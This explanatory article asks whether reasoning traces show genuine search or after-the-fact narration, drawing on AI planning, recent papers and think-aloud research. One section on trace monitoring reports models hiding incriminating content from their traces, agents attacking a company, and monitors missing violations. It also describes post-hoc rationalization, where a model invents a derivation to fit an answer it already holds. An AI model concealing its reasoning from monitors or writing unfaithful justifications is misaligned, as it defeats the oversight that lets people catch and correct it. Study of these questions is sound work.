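# How to tell genuine search from narration in the reasoning traces of language models

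## What a reasoning trace is, and three ways it could relate to the answer

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the leading developers have trained models to write long traces, and these reasoning models do much better than their predecessors on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Many traces look like searches. The model writes down a possible answer or next step (a *candidate*), judges it (an *evaluation*), drops it, and returns to an earlier point to try something else (*backtracking*).

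Whether the answer comes out of that process is a separate and disputed question. Summarizing the state of knowledge for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said that writing traces improves results, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. *Faithfulness* means how well a trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

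### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network takes in all the text so far, including the question, and passes it through a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the layer below. One run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. The top layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. A trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of forward passes, according to OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models*.

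The same network writes the trace and the answer in the same way, with only a marker between them. When the model writes its answer, the whole trace is therefore part of its input. The answer can depend on the trace but doesn't have to, because the network may give any part of its input little or no weight.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the trace has to matter on hard problems. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, results move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. If the network works something out only at layer 40, the first 40 layers of the next pass can't use that result unless the model has written it down as a token, which then enters at the bottom layer. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each needing the one before, must therefore pass through the text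 at some point, so the trace serves as working memory.

This guarantees only that on hard enough tasks the model uses *some* information in the trace, which may not be the plain meaning of the words. It guarantees nothing on easier tasks, because a model may write a long trace for a problem it could have solved without one. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. The argument also depends on the architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a "looped" Transformer, in which a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before any text appears. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible.

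### Training on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes in detail how a reasoning model is trained. The company started with a model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a trace and an answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward if the result was correct. Outputs also earned a reward for putting the trace between the right tags, but no reward depended on the trace's content.

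The training then compares each output with the others in its group. Output *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an "advantage"

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. All 16 get the tags right, so the tag reward cancels out. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each correct output an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct outputs and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

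Training applies the same advantage to the whole output, so in a correct output it reinforces a useless false start or a harmless error as much as the step that solved the problem. Averaged over many samples, a writing habit that doesn't affect correctness should be neither reinforced nor discouraged. This kind of training will therefore favour written search where it helps, but has no particular tendency to remove it where it makes no difference to the answer.

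In DeepSeek's experiment, the R1-Zero model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same period, its outputs grew steadily longer, and it more often reconsidered its steps and tried alternatives. In one much-quoted passage, an intermediate version interrupted its work on an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presents this as a model learning to rethink. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Position*, along with the habit of calling such text "thinking". The joint rise in accuracy and search-like text is suggestive, but the reward would have been the same for any text that ended in the right answer.

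DeepSeek added three kinds of training to R1, the better-known model, that it did not use for R1-Zero. It trained R1 on thousands of traces in a conversational, human-like style, rewarded it for keeping the trace in one language, and applied a safety score to both the trace and the answer. None of these additions tests whether a step is correct or whether the answer uses it. The conversational traces do teach R1 how a person sounds when working through a problem, which is a reason not to infer much from how human its own traces sound.

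### One trace, three possible origins

Take an invented example. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A model writes:

> 8 × 3 = 24. But that leaves an 8 and a 3 over, so it doesn't count. Try a fraction: 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Answer: 8 / (3 − 8/3).

Perhaps the model searched. In that case, it had no solution when it began and wrote 8 × 3 because that is the obvious way to reach 24. In later passes, with that line now in its input, the model detected that two numbers were unused, so it tried another candidate. If the numbers had been 1, 1, 3 and 8, it would have kept 8 × 3 and stopped there, since multiplying by 1 twice changes nothing. As a working definition, *genuine search* means that the model generates candidates and evaluates them, and that its choice depends on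 those evaluations.

The model may instead have memorized the formula, since the puzzle is old and its solution is easy to find on the web. It has also learned from countless worked solutions that people tend to try something that fails first, so it writes a failed attempt before the formula. In that case, deleting the failed attempt would not change the formula it gives. Text that has the form of a search, but whose content does not affect the choice of answer, is *narration*.

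In a worse case, the user adds, "My teacher says it's 8 / (3 − 8/3)." The model settles on that answer before writing the first word of the trace, then writes a plausible derivation that includes a rejected alternative. This is *post-hoc rationalization*, the kind of narration in which the model writes the text to support an answer it already has. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly describes it as plausible reasoning that plays no causal part in the decision. If the teacher had been wrong, a rationalizing model would have distorted the arithmetic to reach the wrong formula. The distinction between rationalizing and giving a remembered answer isn't sharp, since a model may also settle on a remembered answer before it writes anything.

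The text is identical in all of these cases, so reading it can make a case seem more or less likely but can't establish which one occurred. The rules allow up to 3,888 sequences of operations (36 ways to combine a first pair of numbers, then 18, then 6), and the model found the one awkward solution on its second attempt, which suggests it remembered the answer. But a good search can also start with a good guess, and the network may have tried and discarded other candidates in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without writing them down. Such an *internal search* would leave no mark on the text, unlike a *trace-level search*, in which the model writes out its candidates and evaluations and reads them back.

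### Form, correctness and dependence

It is hard to tell whether a trace is a real search partly because the question can mean several things. One is whether the text has the form of a search, with candidates, evaluations and backtracking. Another is whether its steps are correct. A trace is usually called *valid* if each step is legal in the procedure the text claims to follow. A third is whether the answer depends on those steps. A careful reader can determine the form by reading the trace and, for the puzzle above, can check validity with a pocket calculator. Testing dependence requires an experiment, such as changing an evaluation in the trace and letting the model continue from there, or a measurement inside the network.

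A trace can easily have one of these properties without another. Suppose the model had written that 3 − 8/3 = 2/3 and that 8 divided by 2/3 is 24. Both statements are false, yet the text still has the form of a search and the final formula is still right. If anything, the errors are weak evidence that the formula did not come from the calculation. A sum worked out line by line isn't a search, because it includes no alternatives, but the answer may depend on every line. A trace can also be valid throughout even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

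Quanta Magazine recounts a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Extra tokens give the network extra passes, whatever the tokens are. So if deleting a trace lowers accuracy, that shows the model needed something there, but not that it needed the search. A narrower test for genuine search is whether a different evaluation leads to a different choice. The answer may also depend only partly on the trace. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* cautions that even when the trace does feed into the answer, the model may be drawing on other computation that it never puts into words.

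### Why the difference matters

The most ordinary reason to care how a model reached its answer is trust. A model that has memorized the solution for 3, 3, 8, 8 may fail on unfamiliar numbers, and its trace for the familiar puzzle doesn't show this. As Mitchell puts it, one wants the right answer for the right reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. He has a point when anyone can check the result, as with a proof or a program, but the method matters most when nobody can easily check the answer.

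Developers also read traces to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that scan a trace for signs of harmful intent, and they argue that a trace can be useful for this without being a complete record of the model's reasoning. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' traces to work out what had happened, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn. But if a trace is narration, it may give a monitor little information about how the model reached its decision. In a test reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, a result that nobody has explained.

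Reasoning traces appear to be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its own trace better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write incriminating information there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace, and OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's own pre-deployment tests and also concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

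Where a model searches also matters for the theory of mesa-optimization, which concerns trained models that search for outputs that score well on an objective of their own. If a model searches in its trace rather than internally, readers can see the options it weighed and why it chose as it did.

### Who can see the raw text

Most people who use a reasoning model never see its trace. OpenAI shows programmers an optional summary and withholds the original. Google offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" (*Gemini thinking*). According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, many current models return no reasoning text by default, and no setting returns the original. Access used to be wider. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. The companies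 say they withhold traces for safety and to prevent misuse. They also have a commercial motive, since a competitor can train its own model on copied traces.

A summary is a poor basis for deciding whether a search was real, because its writer may have dropped or tidied up the false starts. For its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, though Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. Outsiders also can't edit the reasoning of these systems to see whether the answer changes. When Anthropic returns an empty thinking block, for instance, its server ignores any text that a user writes into the block and restores the original from an encrypted copy.

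Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with raw traces, which the company's hosted models do not provide. Researchers can read an open-weight model's whole trace, change a line, let the model continue from there, and record its activations as it does so. But these models are seldom the strongest, and every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

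## Definitions of search from AI planning

Computer scientists were writing search programs decades before anyone trained a large language model, and they have precise terms for what such programs do. In AI planning, which looks for sequences of actions that lead to a goal, a problem consists of *states* (the situations that can arise), *operators* (the moves that turn one state into another), a start state, and a *goal test* for recognizing a solution. In the 24 puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8, a state is the collection of numbers still in play. An operator replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, and the goal is a lone 24. The solution is a path of three moves:

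3, 3, 8, 8 → 3, 8, 8/3 → 8, 1/3 → 24

The scheme doesn't depend on how a trace is worded, which makes it an attractive standard for judging traces. But researchers have built quite different definitions of search on it, and some of those include things that aren't searches.

### The classical algorithms

The simplest search is generate-and-test, in which the program produces a complete candidate, checks it, and produces another if it fails. Each failure rules out only that candidate. Depth-first search is more efficient. The program extends one partial solution until it succeeds or runs out of moves, then backtracks to the most recent state that still has an untried operator. It must store the states it may return to, and it usually also records the states it has explored to avoid repeating work. Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves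 away, and so on.

A language model can learn to write out such a search step by step. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), each puzzle gives an inventory of resources, rules for converting some resources into others, and a target. No rule increases the total number of resources, so the number of reachable states is finite. The written record marks each state as new or already seen and ends with a plan, which lists the rules to apply. A checking program replays the record and separately carries out the plan. These checks can establish that the written search was legal and that the plan works, but not that the model needed the search to find the plan.

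The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") adds an estimate of how promising each state is. For a state *n* it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of getting from the start to *n* and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. States awaiting exploration sit on an *open list*, and explored ones go on a *closed list*. At each step A* takes the state with the lowest *f* from the open list, and it stops if that state is a goal. Otherwise it moves the state to the closed list and puts the state's successors on the open list.

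Suppose a driver is 1 mile from town A and 4 miles from town B, and the estimated remaining distances are 8 miles from A and 3 miles from B. Then *f*(A) = 9 and *f*(B) = 7, so A* explores B first even though A is nearer. If the road from B to the destination is 4 miles long, the destination joins the open list with *f* = 8. Since 8 is lower than 9, A* takes the destination next and stops without exploring A. The route it has found is the shortest as long as *h* never overestimates, because any route through A must then be at least 9 miles long. If the estimate from A had been 5 miles, *f*(A) would have been 6 and A* would have explored A first.

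In A*, a different evaluation leads to a different choice of what to explore, as the working definition of genuine search requires. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Researchers have trained language models on A* runs written in ordinary language, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026). But when a model writes the steps of A*, no code forces its choices to follow from those steps.

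Planning researchers call a search *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and *sound* if everything it returns is a solution. Depth-first search over a finite set of states is complete if it avoids cycles. Both properties depend on how a procedure behaves on every problem it might face, so one trace can't establish either. A trace that ends in a wrong answer does show that the procedure is unsound, and a trace in which it gives up on a solvable problem shows that it is incomplete.

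The hard part of most searches is judging an unfinished state. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) lists several approaches: scoring the quality of each step, estimating the chance of an eventual solution, detecting dead ends, or waiting for complete answers and judging only those. It also identifies a difficulty peculiar to models that learn from running records of searches. Such a model may judge a state by the path that led to it instead of by the state itself. In the puzzle, 8 and 1/3 are one move from a solution, however the solver reached them. But a model could learn that success tends to follow three failures, and write evaluations that sound right but have little to do with the numbers.

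### Systematic exploration

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) applies the planning scheme to real traces. It defines a problem as a tuple (*S*, *T*, *s*₀, *G*), where *S* is the set of states, *s*₀ the start state and *G* the set of goals. *T*(*s*′, *s*) equals 1 if a solver can move directly from *s*′ to *s*, and 0 otherwise. A *dead end* is a non-goal state with no direct move to an unexplored state.

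An exploration is *systematic* if it meets three conditions. *Validity* requires *T* to allow every move from one state in the trace to the next. *Effectiveness* requires the trace to contain at least one goal. *Necessity* rules out superfluous states, so cutting any part of the trace must make it invalid or leave it with fewer goals or dead ends. Lu and colleagues call an exploration that breaks any of these conditions "wandering" and sort the failures into eight types.

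| Class | Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | The model explores a state outside the problem |
| | Procedure omission | It skips part of the space or stops early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | It repeats work it has already done |
| | Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same few steps without end |
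| Evaluation error | State staleness | It works from an out-of-date state |
| | Execution error | It gets a calculation or lookup wrong |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer contradicts or leaves out part of the trace |

The eight tasks used to find these errors have standard procedures, and include counting letters, factorizing numbers, listing permutations and the 24 game. In one example, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had to count the letter *h* in a string of 80 characters. It skipped six letters in a row, continued past the end of the string to position 94, and reported five *h*s when there were four.

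Seven of the tasks have only examples of this kind, which don't show how common the errors are. Lu and colleagues measured performance on one task, in which models had to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. They scored six models by the share of orderings each found. The share fell for every model as the number of orderings grew, and it fell soonest for the smaller models. The strongest models tested were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

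Another problem is that the prompts let the model think freely and then ask for a record of its search in a fixed format as part of the answer, so the program checks a record written after the thinking. The open-weight model QwQ-32B, for example, had to list the orderings of eight 1s and a single 2. Its thinking correctly counted nine and described how to reach those with the 2 in the middle, but repeatedly called writing out every step impractical. It then submitted a record with two orderings, "acknowledging that it's incomplete but follows the format". Lu and colleagues class this as incorrect backtracking, and the record does jump back to the start. But at least part of the failure came from writing the record, and low scores on longer lists could have the same cause.

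#### A trace that looks worse in excerpt

Another example shows how an excerpt can misleadingly make a trace look like narration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. In the shortened trace that Lu and colleagues print in their main text, the model tries 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, gets 19, and tries the same sum three more times, once in a different order. Then it gives the correct answer, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2), which appears nowhere earlier in the excerpt.

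The full trace in the appendix does contain the answer. After dozens of failed attempts, the model wrote that 8 × 3 makes 24 and that it had no 3. It then made 3 from 13 − 10, using 10 = 12 − 2, and checked the result. After finding the solution, it made well over a hundred more attempts, including the same sum that makes 19. Lu and colleagues printed the excerpt to illustrate repetition, so they had no reason to include the discovery. The full trace contains a derivation of the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer depended on that derivation.

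#### How small omissions add up

Lu and colleagues also offer a simple model of why careless search fails on hard problems. The model uses a tree of depth *d* in which every state has two possible moves and *m* of the end points are solutions. The solver has plenty of time but sometimes overlooks a branch and everything below it. Let *q* be the chance that, at any one decision, it keeps the branch leading to a particular solution.

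To reach that solution it must keep the right branch every time, which in their formula has probability *q*^(*d*−1). (They describe the tree as needing *d* decisions, so the exponent should arguably be *d*, but this barely changes the results.) It misses that solution with probability 1 − *q*^(*d*−1). If the misses are independent, it misses all *m* solutions with that probability raised to the power *m*, so its chance of finding at least one is

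*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

Suppose a solver keeps the right branch 95% of the time (*q* = 0.95) on a problem with ten solutions. At depth 10, *q*⁹ is about 0.63 and *p* is more than 0.999. At depth 50, *q*⁴⁹ is about 0.08 and *p* is about 0.57. At depth 100, *p* is about 0.06. This solver would therefore score nearly full marks on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions, and its weakness would appear only on deeper ones.

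The formula depends on an independence assumption that Lu and colleagues don't state and that often fails in real trees. Solutions that lie close together share most of their branches, so overlooking one shared branch near the root loses them all. If the ten solutions at depth 50 had their first 40 branches in common, *p* could not exceed 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. The model is also only illustrative, since Lu and colleagues don't estimate *q* for any language model.

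#### What the definition lets in and keeps out

The three conditions give some odd results when used as a test for search. For example, no expression makes 24 from 1, 1, 1 and 1, so a program that tries every combination and reports failure has searched perfectly. Yet its trace fails the effectiveness condition because it contains no goal state.

Backtracking can violate validity. The operators of the 24 puzzle combine numbers but never split them, so a solver that jumps from a dead end to an earlier state makes a move that *T* does not allow. Ordinary depth-first search therefore counts as invalid unless return moves are added to *T*. *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025) avoids the problem by treating a return as a different kind of event, with a separate rule that sends a failed state back to one of its ancestors.

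These faults are easy to repair. A more serious fault is that the definition lets in narration. A model that recites a memorized solution can write a straight path from the start to the goal, with only legal moves and nothing superfluous (assuming that a trimmed trace must still begin at the start state). That counts as systematic exploration, although the model explored nothing. The long Claude trace fails because it repeats itself and several times uses numbers that aren't available, but it may well have been a real search, since a search can be sloppy. Lu and colleagues have defined the quality of an exploration, and a trace can score well or badly on that whether or not the answer depends on it.

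The unfaithful conclusion is the error closest to the question of dependence. If a model derives *x* = 5 and then concludes that *x* = 7, the conclusion didn't come from the derivation. Lu and colleagues observed a milder case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to list all its attempts at a 24 game and recalled only a few. The list was incomplete, but the answer could still have come from the search.

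### Search as computation of variable length

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define search by how a computation unfolds, regardless of its quality. They want evaluators to stop treating correct answers as proof of reasoning, because a model can also produce them by *memorization*, which is near-exact recall of training text, or by what they call *comprehension*, which is the use of learned associations that survive rewording. For example, the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer a benchmark question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. They describe reasoning, by contrast, as a search through intermediate steps, an idea they trace to John Locke.

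In their formal version, an input *x* leads to a chain of states,

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁).

At each step, the system chooses the next function based on the state it has reached. It stops at the first *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1, where *H* tests whether it has reached the goal. A program that always applies the same three functions in the same order isn't searching, however complicated the functions are, because neither its next step nor its stopping time depends on the intermediate states.

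#### Why one forward pass is not enough

Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text because a network has a fixed number of layers. The same limit applies to search. Harder problems may need more steps, so for any given network, some problems will need more steps than it can perform in one pass.

Nwadike and colleagues cite results by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that make this precise. With limited numerical precision, one pass of a Transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that many step-by-step problems lie outside this class. Writing intermediate tokens removes the limit. In an idealized setting, a Transformer that may write *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n* can simulate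 *t*(*n*) steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a trace must be free to vary in length and object to studies that fix it at, say, three or five steps.

Adding recurrence, in which a network carries a hidden state from one token to the next, does not automatically let it take more dependent steps. Developers favour designs that process many tokens at once because these train efficiently on modern hardware, but this parallelism limits the number of such steps. Merrill and colleagues proved a similar limit for state-space models such as Mamba, which are nominally recurrent. Designs that loop over their own layers can take more steps, but usually only up to a preset maximum.

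All this concerns search of unlimited depth, but many searches are short. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that repeatedly refines its hidden state without writing any words. At each step of a multiple-choice question, they decoded the probability it gave each option. The probabilities were spread out during an initial exploratory phase, then concentrated on one option. In 32% of cases the model later switched to another option, mostly the correct one, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the exploratory phase became 54% shorter.

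This might not count as backtracking in AI planning, since changing the preferred option needn't involve returning to an earlier state. Still, the amount of computation varied with the difficulty of the options, and there was no reasoning trace. A model's success on a problem that calls for a modest search is therefore poor evidence that it searched in its text.

Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can happen internally. They argue for studying traces largely on practical grounds, because outsiders can seldom inspect the activations of the leading models. They acknowledge that a trace may be unfaithful and propose to test for this by changing steps that ought to matter. They treat validity as a separate property to measure.

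#### An algorithm with nothing to choose between

The binary algorithm for the greatest common divisor shows where their definition is too broad. Given two positive whole numbers, it halves both if both are even and remembers a factor of 2. If only one is even, it halves that one. If both are odd and they differ, it replaces the larger with the difference. It stops when the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes through

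(48, 18) → (24, 9) → (12, 9) → (6, 9) → (3, 9) → (3, 6) → (3, 3),

and the answer is 3 times the remembered 2, which is 6.

Each step depends on the current pair, and so does when the algorithm stops. If it starts from 7 and 7, for example, it takes no steps. The algorithm fully satisfies the definition, but it never has two options to choose between and never rejects anything, so in the ordinary sense it calculates rather than searches. The same is true of long division and of most programs that repeat a step until some condition holds.

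*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a set of candidate moves, *A*(*s*ₜ), for each state *s*ₜ. The system takes one of these moves, *a*ₜ, and arrives at *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The central question is how the system controls its exploration of the alternatives, including when it drops one and goes back. For the divisor algorithm, *A*(*s*ₜ) never has more than one member. A better definition of search would keep Nwadike and colleagues' requirement that later steps depend on earlier states, and would also require the system to have more than one candidate and to choose between them on the basis of its evaluations. This is close to the working definition of genuine search, but it also covers searches that leave no trace.

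### When written reflection helps

If a model's evaluations steer its later choices, writing out a search should have a measurable advantage over making many separate guesses. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyzes when it does. The paper treats a solution as a path of *n* steps with up to *W* options at each. If the model picks a correct step with probability at most *p*, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most *p*ⁿ, which is about 1 in 7,500 when *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 40.

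In their account of search within a trace, the model writes an attempt and, if it is wrong, a reflection that names one step as the mistake. Both stay in the context, and the next attempt begins either from scratch or from some earlier point. Each time a reflection names step *a* after the partial solution *h*, the model's score for that step falls by a fixed amount η:

ℓ(*a* | *h*) = ℓ₀(*a* | *h*) − η · *n*(*h*, *a*),

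where ℓ₀ is the original score and *n*(*h*, *a*) is the number of times a reflection has named the step. Each mention multiplies the step's odds against its rivals by *e*^(−η). With η = 1, three mentions make it about 20 times less likely relative to them.

How much a reflection narrows the search then depends mostly on which step it identifies as the error. If an attempt went wrong at its first step, identifying that step rules out every attempt that begins the same way, while identifying the last step rules out only one ending. Wolf and colleagues prove how slow the search can be for attempts of *n* steps. Suppose every wrong path in the first half branches at least two ways, and reflections identify only steps in the second half until they have eliminated all the errors there. Then the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or about a million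 attempts for *n* = 40.

Early diagnosis changes the picture completely. Suppose that, once an error has occurred in *m*ᵣ failed attempts, reflection identifies it as the earliest mistake with probability at least *p*ᵣ. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is at most about

*nWm*ᵣ + (*nW* / *p*ᵣη) · log(1/γ) + (1/*p*ᵣ²) · log(1/δ),

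where γ is the lowest probability that the original model gives to continuing correctly from a correct partial solution. If the other quantities stay fixed, this grows roughly in proportion to the length of the solution, while the number of independent guesses needed can grow exponentially. Late diagnosis is expensive: if reflection points to a step that comes some way after the real mistake, the cost rises exponentially with the gap. Encouragement can also do harm, because raising the score of a step that only looks right lowers the chance of success.

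A trace may contain "Wait, that's wrong" twenty times, but the remark helps only if it affects later choices, making the model less likely to go down the same path again. In the long 24-game trace, Claude wrote 12 × 2 = 24 at least four times before it found the solution, each time noting that this left numbers unused. It kept returning to this branch even though the remaining numbers, 13 and 8, can't be combined with 24 to make 24.

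The theory assumes that this doesn't happen, since a model must never restart from a point after a step it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues report that current reasoning models break this rule and fall into loops, which account for many of their failures. In an extreme case reported by Lu and colleagues, QwQ-32B was given the same four numbers, repeated a loop between two expressions 90 times, and reached its token limit without giving an answer.

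Wolf and colleagues also suggest how training could produce real search. They assume that each stage of training adds one more attempt to the trace, and that a reflection points to the first wrong step with probability *p*ᵣ and otherwise to the last correct one. The scoring rule above, with η = log(*p*ᵣ / (1 − *p*ᵣ)), is then the best way to use the reflections. If reflections are right 80% of the time, η is about 1.4. They stress that this is an idealization and doesn't describe how reinforcement learning proceeds. The argument gives a reason why rewards for correct answers might teach a model to act on its own criticism, but it doesn't establish whether they have done so in any particular model.

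In experiments with small models, they planted a single error in chains of arithmetic and in solutions to equations, then asked a model with 4 billion parameters to find the earliest wrong step. It picked the exact step in a fair share of cases and a later one in others. They also took traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, cut each trace at intervals of about 1,000 tokens, and estimated how often the model would reach the right answer if it continued from each cut. This rate generally climbed towards 1 in successful traces, with some reversals, but stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones.

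Some of that climb is inevitable, because the later part of a successful trace may already contain the answer. The changes from one self-correction to the next are more informative. Most were small, some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it greatly, so search-like passages within one trace seem to vary widely in how much they matter. But a self-correction usually contains both a judgment of the old attempt and a new idea, and either could account for a large gain. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to keep the new idea and change the judgment.

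## Definitions of search from cognitive science, and what verbal reports can show

AI researchers defined search for programs whose code they could read. Psychologists who asked whether people search had to judge from what people did and what they said while doing it. Someone reading a reasoning trace is in much the same position, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to trust verbal reports.

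### Problem spaces and think-aloud transcripts

*Human Problem Solving* (1972), by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, gives the classic account of problem solving as search through a *problem space*. A problem space has the same parts as a planning problem in AI: states, operators, a starting state and a goal. The two are similar because Newell and Simon were also founders of AI. In a problem space, the states are states of knowledge, and the space depends on how the solver represents the problem. Two people may represent the same puzzle differently and so have different moves available, which means a researcher has to infer which space each person is using.

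Much of Newell and Simon's evidence came from the *think-aloud method*, in which people say whatever comes to mind as they work. In one puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. A solver can quickly see that T is 0, because 5 + 5 = 10, and that R is odd, because it is the last digit of L + L plus the carried 1. Newell and Simon split the transcript into short phrases, inferred what the solver knew after each, and drew the result as a *problem behaviour graph*. Each node is a state, and applying an operator adds a node to the right. If the solver returns to an earlier state, the analyst draws that state again underneath and continues from there.

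The invented trace for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is short enough to code in full.

| Phrase in the trace | Coding | Numbers in play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Starting state | 3, 3, 8, 8 |
| "8 × 3 = 24" | Multiply 8 by 3 | 3, 8, 24 |
| "But that leaves an 8 and a 3 over, so it doesn't count" | Goal test fails | 3, 8, 24 |
| "Try a fraction" | Return to the start | 3, 3, 8, 8 |
| "3 − 8/3 = 1/3" | Divide 8 by 3, then subtract the result from 3 | 3, 8, 8/3, then 8, 1/3 |
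| "8 divided by 1/3 is 24" | Divide 8 by 1/3; goal test succeeds | 24 |

The graph has two rows:

3, 3, 8, 8 → 3, 8, 24

3, 3, 8, 8 → 3, 8, 8/3 → 8, 1/3 → 24

Coding even this small example requires judgement. "Try a fraction" doesn't mention going back, so the coder infers the return from the next calculation, which uses both 3s, because only the starting state has both. The model also drops the state 3, 8, 24 without trying any operator on it. That state is a dead end, but nothing in the trace suggests that the model checked. Another coder might conclude that the model was working in a different problem space, in which each state is a whole formula and 8 × 3 was one that failed.

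Newell and Simon then wrote condition-action rules to reproduce the graph. For this trace, one rule might be "if two of the numbers multiply to 24, multiply them", and another "if 24 appears with numbers left over, go back to the start". The rules predict how a solver will approach new puzzles. For example, a solver given 4, 6 and two other numbers should begin with 4 × 6.

A successful prediction shows that the rules capture a stable pattern, but not that the person was searching. Someone who had looked up the answer and pretended to work it out could produce the same transcript, and therefore the same graph. Newell and Simon had little reason to suspect their volunteers of this, but it is a real possibility with a language model.

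### When talking aloud reports thought

K. Anders Ericsson and Simon set out the conditions for trusting verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later in the book *Protocol Analysis*. People should speak while they work, because memories of a thought process fade and people fill the gaps with guesses. They should say only what is already in their attention. The experimenter may remind them to keep talking but should not ask why they did something.

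The theory behind these rules is that thoughts pass through working memory, and that a person can voice its contents without disturbing them. If a thought is already in words, saying it takes almost no extra effort. Describing a mental image takes extra time but shouldn't change what the person does next. Explaining a choice requires new thoughts, which may change what the person does next. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) fits this account. Plain thinking aloud had no reliable effect on performance, whereas asking people to describe or explain what they were doing tended to improve it. However, *Understanding learning within a commercial video game* (2015) cites a think-aloud study whose participants felt observed and judged, which influenced how they performed.

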